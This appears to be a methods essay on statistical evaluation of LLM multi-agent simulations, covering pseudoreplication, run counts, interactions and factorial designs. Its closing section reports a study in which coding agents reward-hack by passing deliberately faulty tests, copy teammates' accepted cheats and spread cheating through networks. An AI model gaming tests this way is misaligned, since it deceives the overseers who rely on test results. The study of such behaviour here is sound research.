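A woodlot either survives or dies, so a run with five agents yields one result. Counting each agent as a separate result is a more tempting mistake when each has its own number, such as how many trees it cut. If one agent overcuts and the other four retaliate, the five numbers largely reflect one event. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting the packets as separate evidence is called pseudoreplication. The safe default is to summarise each run as one number and compare those numbers.

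The cost of ignoring this depends on how alike agents in the same run are. If ρ is the correlation between them and k is the number of agents, counting agents overstates the amount of evidence by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Zheng and colleagues estimated ρ at between −0.079 and 0.129. At the upper end, the factor for eight agents is about 1.9, so they carry about as much information as four independent agents. At the same correlation, the factor for 256 agents would be about 34, and they would carry less information than eight independent agents. At the lower end, there was no sign of dependence. These correlations are more direct evidence on independence than the drift that Zheng and colleagues emphasise, because agents can all drift without influencing one another.

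When the run is the unit of analysis, a few runs can establish little. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in only two of them does every result in one setting beat every result in the other. A separation that complete therefore has a 2 in 20 chance of arising at random, so three runs against three can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out. With five runs against five, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008. *The Memory Curse* used three runs per setting, so its strongest evidence is the patterns that recur across models and games.

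More full runs are feasible for some societies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated one month of a Reddit-like technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed, to separate regular patterns from chance variation.

### How many runs a claim of necessity needs

Suppose the woodlot dies in all n runs without memory. If each run had a probability p of surviving, the chance of seeing no survivors would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

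(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the component, none passing | Upper limit on the probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a behaviour fails to appear in three out of three runs without a component, it could still occur in most such runs. In the woodlot example at the start, there were no survivors in 20 runs without memory, but the true survival rate could still be as high as about one in seven.

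Showing that a component contributes takes far fewer runs than showing that it is necessary. If all five runs with memory pass and all five without it fail, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008). But the woodlots without memory could still have a 45% chance of surviving. Many of the experiments described so far used three to five runs per setting, which is enough to detect large effects but not to establish necessity.

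The experimenter also has to decide beforehand what counts as "about zero". With an upper limit of 5%, one surviving woodlot doesn't rule out necessity, but it raises the number of runs required from 59 to 93. The same arithmetic applies to sufficiency, where 59 passes in 59 runs put the probability of passing at 95% or more.

For a woodlot with 60 model calls per run, 59 runs take 3,540 calls. Most researchers could not run a 15-day town 59 times. They would have to test necessity in a shorter or smaller version and then check a few full runs for the same pattern.

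### What removing one component at a time misses

A woodlot with both private memories and a public ledger has two ways of exposing an overcutter. Suppose these percentages of runs survive:

| | Ledger | No ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 90 | 90 |
| No memory | 90 | 0 |

Removing only memory or only the ledger from a woodlot that has both has no effect, while adding either one to a woodlot with neither raises survival by 90 points. Running all four combinations shows that memory and the ledger are substitutes.

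The interaction effect measures how much the benefit of memory depends on the ledger. Memory adds 0 points with the ledger and 90 without it, so the interaction is 0 − 90 = −90 points. If two components are both helpful, a negative interaction suggests that they can replace each other, and a positive one suggests that they work better together.

The public goods results in *The Memory Curse* are a real example, with model and memory as the two factors. The figures are cooperation rates, in per cent, for agents that reasoned in writing.

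| Model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 9.3 |

Memory had an effect of 75.4 points in GPT-OSS-120B and 9.3 points in Mistral-7B, so the interaction effect is 66.1 points. A researcher who tested only GPT-OSS-120B would conclude that these agents don't contribute without memory, while one who tested only Mistral-7B would find memory slightly helpful. The average effect, 42 points, is far from the effect in either model. With two rounds of history, the standard deviation between runs was under 3 points for both models, so an interaction this large is unlikely to be noise.

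A third factor can change the picture again. This table adds Llama-3.3-70B and the condition in which agents output only an action.

| Model | Written reasoning | No history | Last 2 rounds | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 0.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 0.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 2.9 | 99.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

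Turning off written reasoning changes the effect of memory by 4 points in GPT-OSS-120B, which may have reasoned anyway, and by 97 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Whether two factors interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If memory raises cooperation from 10% to 20% in one model and from 40% to 80% in another, the effects differ by 30 percentage points, but cooperation doubles in both. Memory and model therefore interact on an additive scale but not on a ratio scale. The experimenter should choose the scale along with the threshold.

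### A factorial design and its cost

A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen factors' values. For the woodlot, the factors could be the model (one of two), the memory lines (present or swapped for a matched replacement), and the stated goal (present or swapped for a matched replacement). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. With 20 runs per setting, the experiment takes 160 runs and 9,600 model calls.

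Changing one factor at a time would need only four settings and 80 runs, but each comparison would be between two groups of 20 runs. In the factorial design, every run helps estimate the average effect of every factor, so each comparison is between two groups of 80. Changing one factor at a time would need 320 runs to match that, and it still wouldn't measure interactions between factors.

Interactions are harder to estimate because they are differences between differences. In this design, the standard error of a two-way interaction is twice that of an average effect, so equal precision takes four times as many runs. Twenty runs per setting would be enough to detect an interaction like the 66-point one above but could easily miss one of 10 points.

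To test claims of necessity, the experimenter could then do 59 new runs in each setting where none of the 20 runs passed. The first 20 can't count toward the 59 because they determined which settings to pursue. With three such settings, the total is 160 + 177 = 337 runs, or about 20,000 calls.

The cost of testing every combination multiplies as factors gain levels. Three models, three memory windows and two goals make 18 settings. The main experiment in *The Memory Curse* had seven models, four games, nine windows and three repeats, or 756 runs of up to 500 rounds. Leaving out combinations saves money but can make it impossible to tell which factor caused an effect. *TerraLingua*, for instance, changed food and memory together in its abundance setting, and no run combined abundant food with a short memory.

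*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions become more alike, shows how testing many conditions can use up the available runs. Three models, four topics and three seeds make 36 combinations. Each combination ran once with agents working alone, once on each of three networks, and once more on each network with each of three strategies for preserving differences, for a total of 468 runs. But the three seeds also fixed the agents' starting opinions and two of the networks. According to the paper, the 36 combinations therefore aren't independent replications, and its tests show consistency across these combinations but not whether the results generalise beyond them.

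The model isn't a single component, so a large effect from swapping it shows that something about the model matters but not what.

### Switching components in *Shachi*

These designs are easier to run with a modular program like *Shachi*. Its environment sends each agent an observation, receives an action and passes any messages between agents, so an experimenter can replace an agent's memory without rewriting the market or auction in which the agent acts.

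The developers first checked that rebuilding existing agents in this form didn't change their behaviour. In eight published tasks, the rebuilt agents came closer to the original results than random or stripped-down baselines did. In three of them, an equivalence test on 30 samples placed the difference within a predefined margin. This is better evidence of matching behaviour than the lack of a significant difference, which can mean only that the sample was small.

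They then moved GPT-4o agents between tasks. In an auction, an agent with neither configuration nor memory scored 38% lower than the agent built for the auction, which had both. An agent with memory but no configuration scored 8% lower. Most of the loss seems to come from the missing memory, but the comparison isn't a clean ablation because the agents came from different tasks and stored their memories differently. The auction score also measures one agent's success against two rivals, so it doesn't show whether any collective pattern depends on memory.

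In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents took a test of cognitive biases with their memories from a simulated social network or economy intact. The two kinds of memory shifted different biases. For example, agents from the economy became more attached to things they owned and less averse to losses. The experiment had no control group with equally long but irrelevant memories.

The developers also simulated a stock market around the US tariff announcement of April 2025, adding one component at a time. They ran each setting five times and measured the ratio of buy to sell orders for a chemical stock and a technology stock.

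| Setting | Chemical stock | Technology stock |
|---|---|---|
| No information about tariffs | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Headline in the configuration | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Headline, and research summary in memory | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Headline, summary and daily news tool | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The developers conclude that background knowledge weakened the agents' reaction to the headline. But these settings cover only four of the eight combinations, so the effect of the summary is known only for agents that had the headline and no news tool. The summary described how tariff announcements had lowered share prices, and on its own it might have made agents sell. Testing the other four combinations would have taken 20 more runs.

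Each component also brought new information about tariffs, so the experiment tests the information more than the component. Putting the research summary in the configuration instead of memory would help separate their effects. The published table gives only averages, so we can't tell whether a change of 0.11 is larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used preregistered experiments to study how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told it not to tailor its code to the tests, and to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test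 expected.

Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid stored a protocol with the design, sample size, main outcome, planned comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis. In most experiments, software flagged suspicious code, and language models that weren't shown the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna.

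Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In an early experiment, the teammates were live agents. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. But Vaid hadn't assigned which agents saw a cheat, and a problem that led one agent to cheat might have led its teammates to cheat too.

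Vaid therefore planted records containing a real cheater's code and changed one feature per condition. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six attempts at each of the same 14 problems. These agents saw a fixed record and never affected one another, so each can reasonably count as a separate run. Attempts at the same problem may still be alike, so Vaid compared conditions on the same problem.

The series also shows how testing a missing combination of conditions can overturn an explanation. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 33% did in the first round of teamwork, when the record was still empty. However, the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. A later experiment gave this sentence to lone agents and removed it for teams.

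| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 44% |
| In a team, empty record | 6% | 33% |

The sentence raised cheating in both rows, and being in a team did not raise it in either column. These figures come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of the sentence is too large to dismiss.

Approval contributed to copying but was not necessary for it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 68% when the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

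The label and the sentence about acceptance might be partial substitutes, since both signal that passing the tests is enough. With both present, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. Removing only the label reduced this to 74, and removing only the sentence reduced it to 68. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 of 84 cheated, fewer than the 61 we would expect if the two reductions simply added up. Partial substitutes would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is small enough to be chance.

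The effect of exposure also depended on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. By the formula above, its probability of cheating in this setting is below 3.5%, although 84 attempts at 14 problems provide somewhat less evidence than 84 independent runs. Exposure was therefore not sufficient to cause cheating in every model.

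When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the carry-over seems to have depended on the conversation itself.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat was approved than after. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The medium also mattered. A note in the record from an honest agent that had given up on the task had almost no effect.

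The reported total of 20,111 agents counts the same agents again in each round. Counting them once in the two largest multi-round experiments would reduce it to about 12,400. How agents are counted matters most in the large-network experiment, where agents saw their neighbours' code and could influence one another. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each, so the experiment had 12 independent populations.

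On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Judging by the counts, four of the 12 networks worked on this second problem, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from the other eight, which all worked on the first problem.
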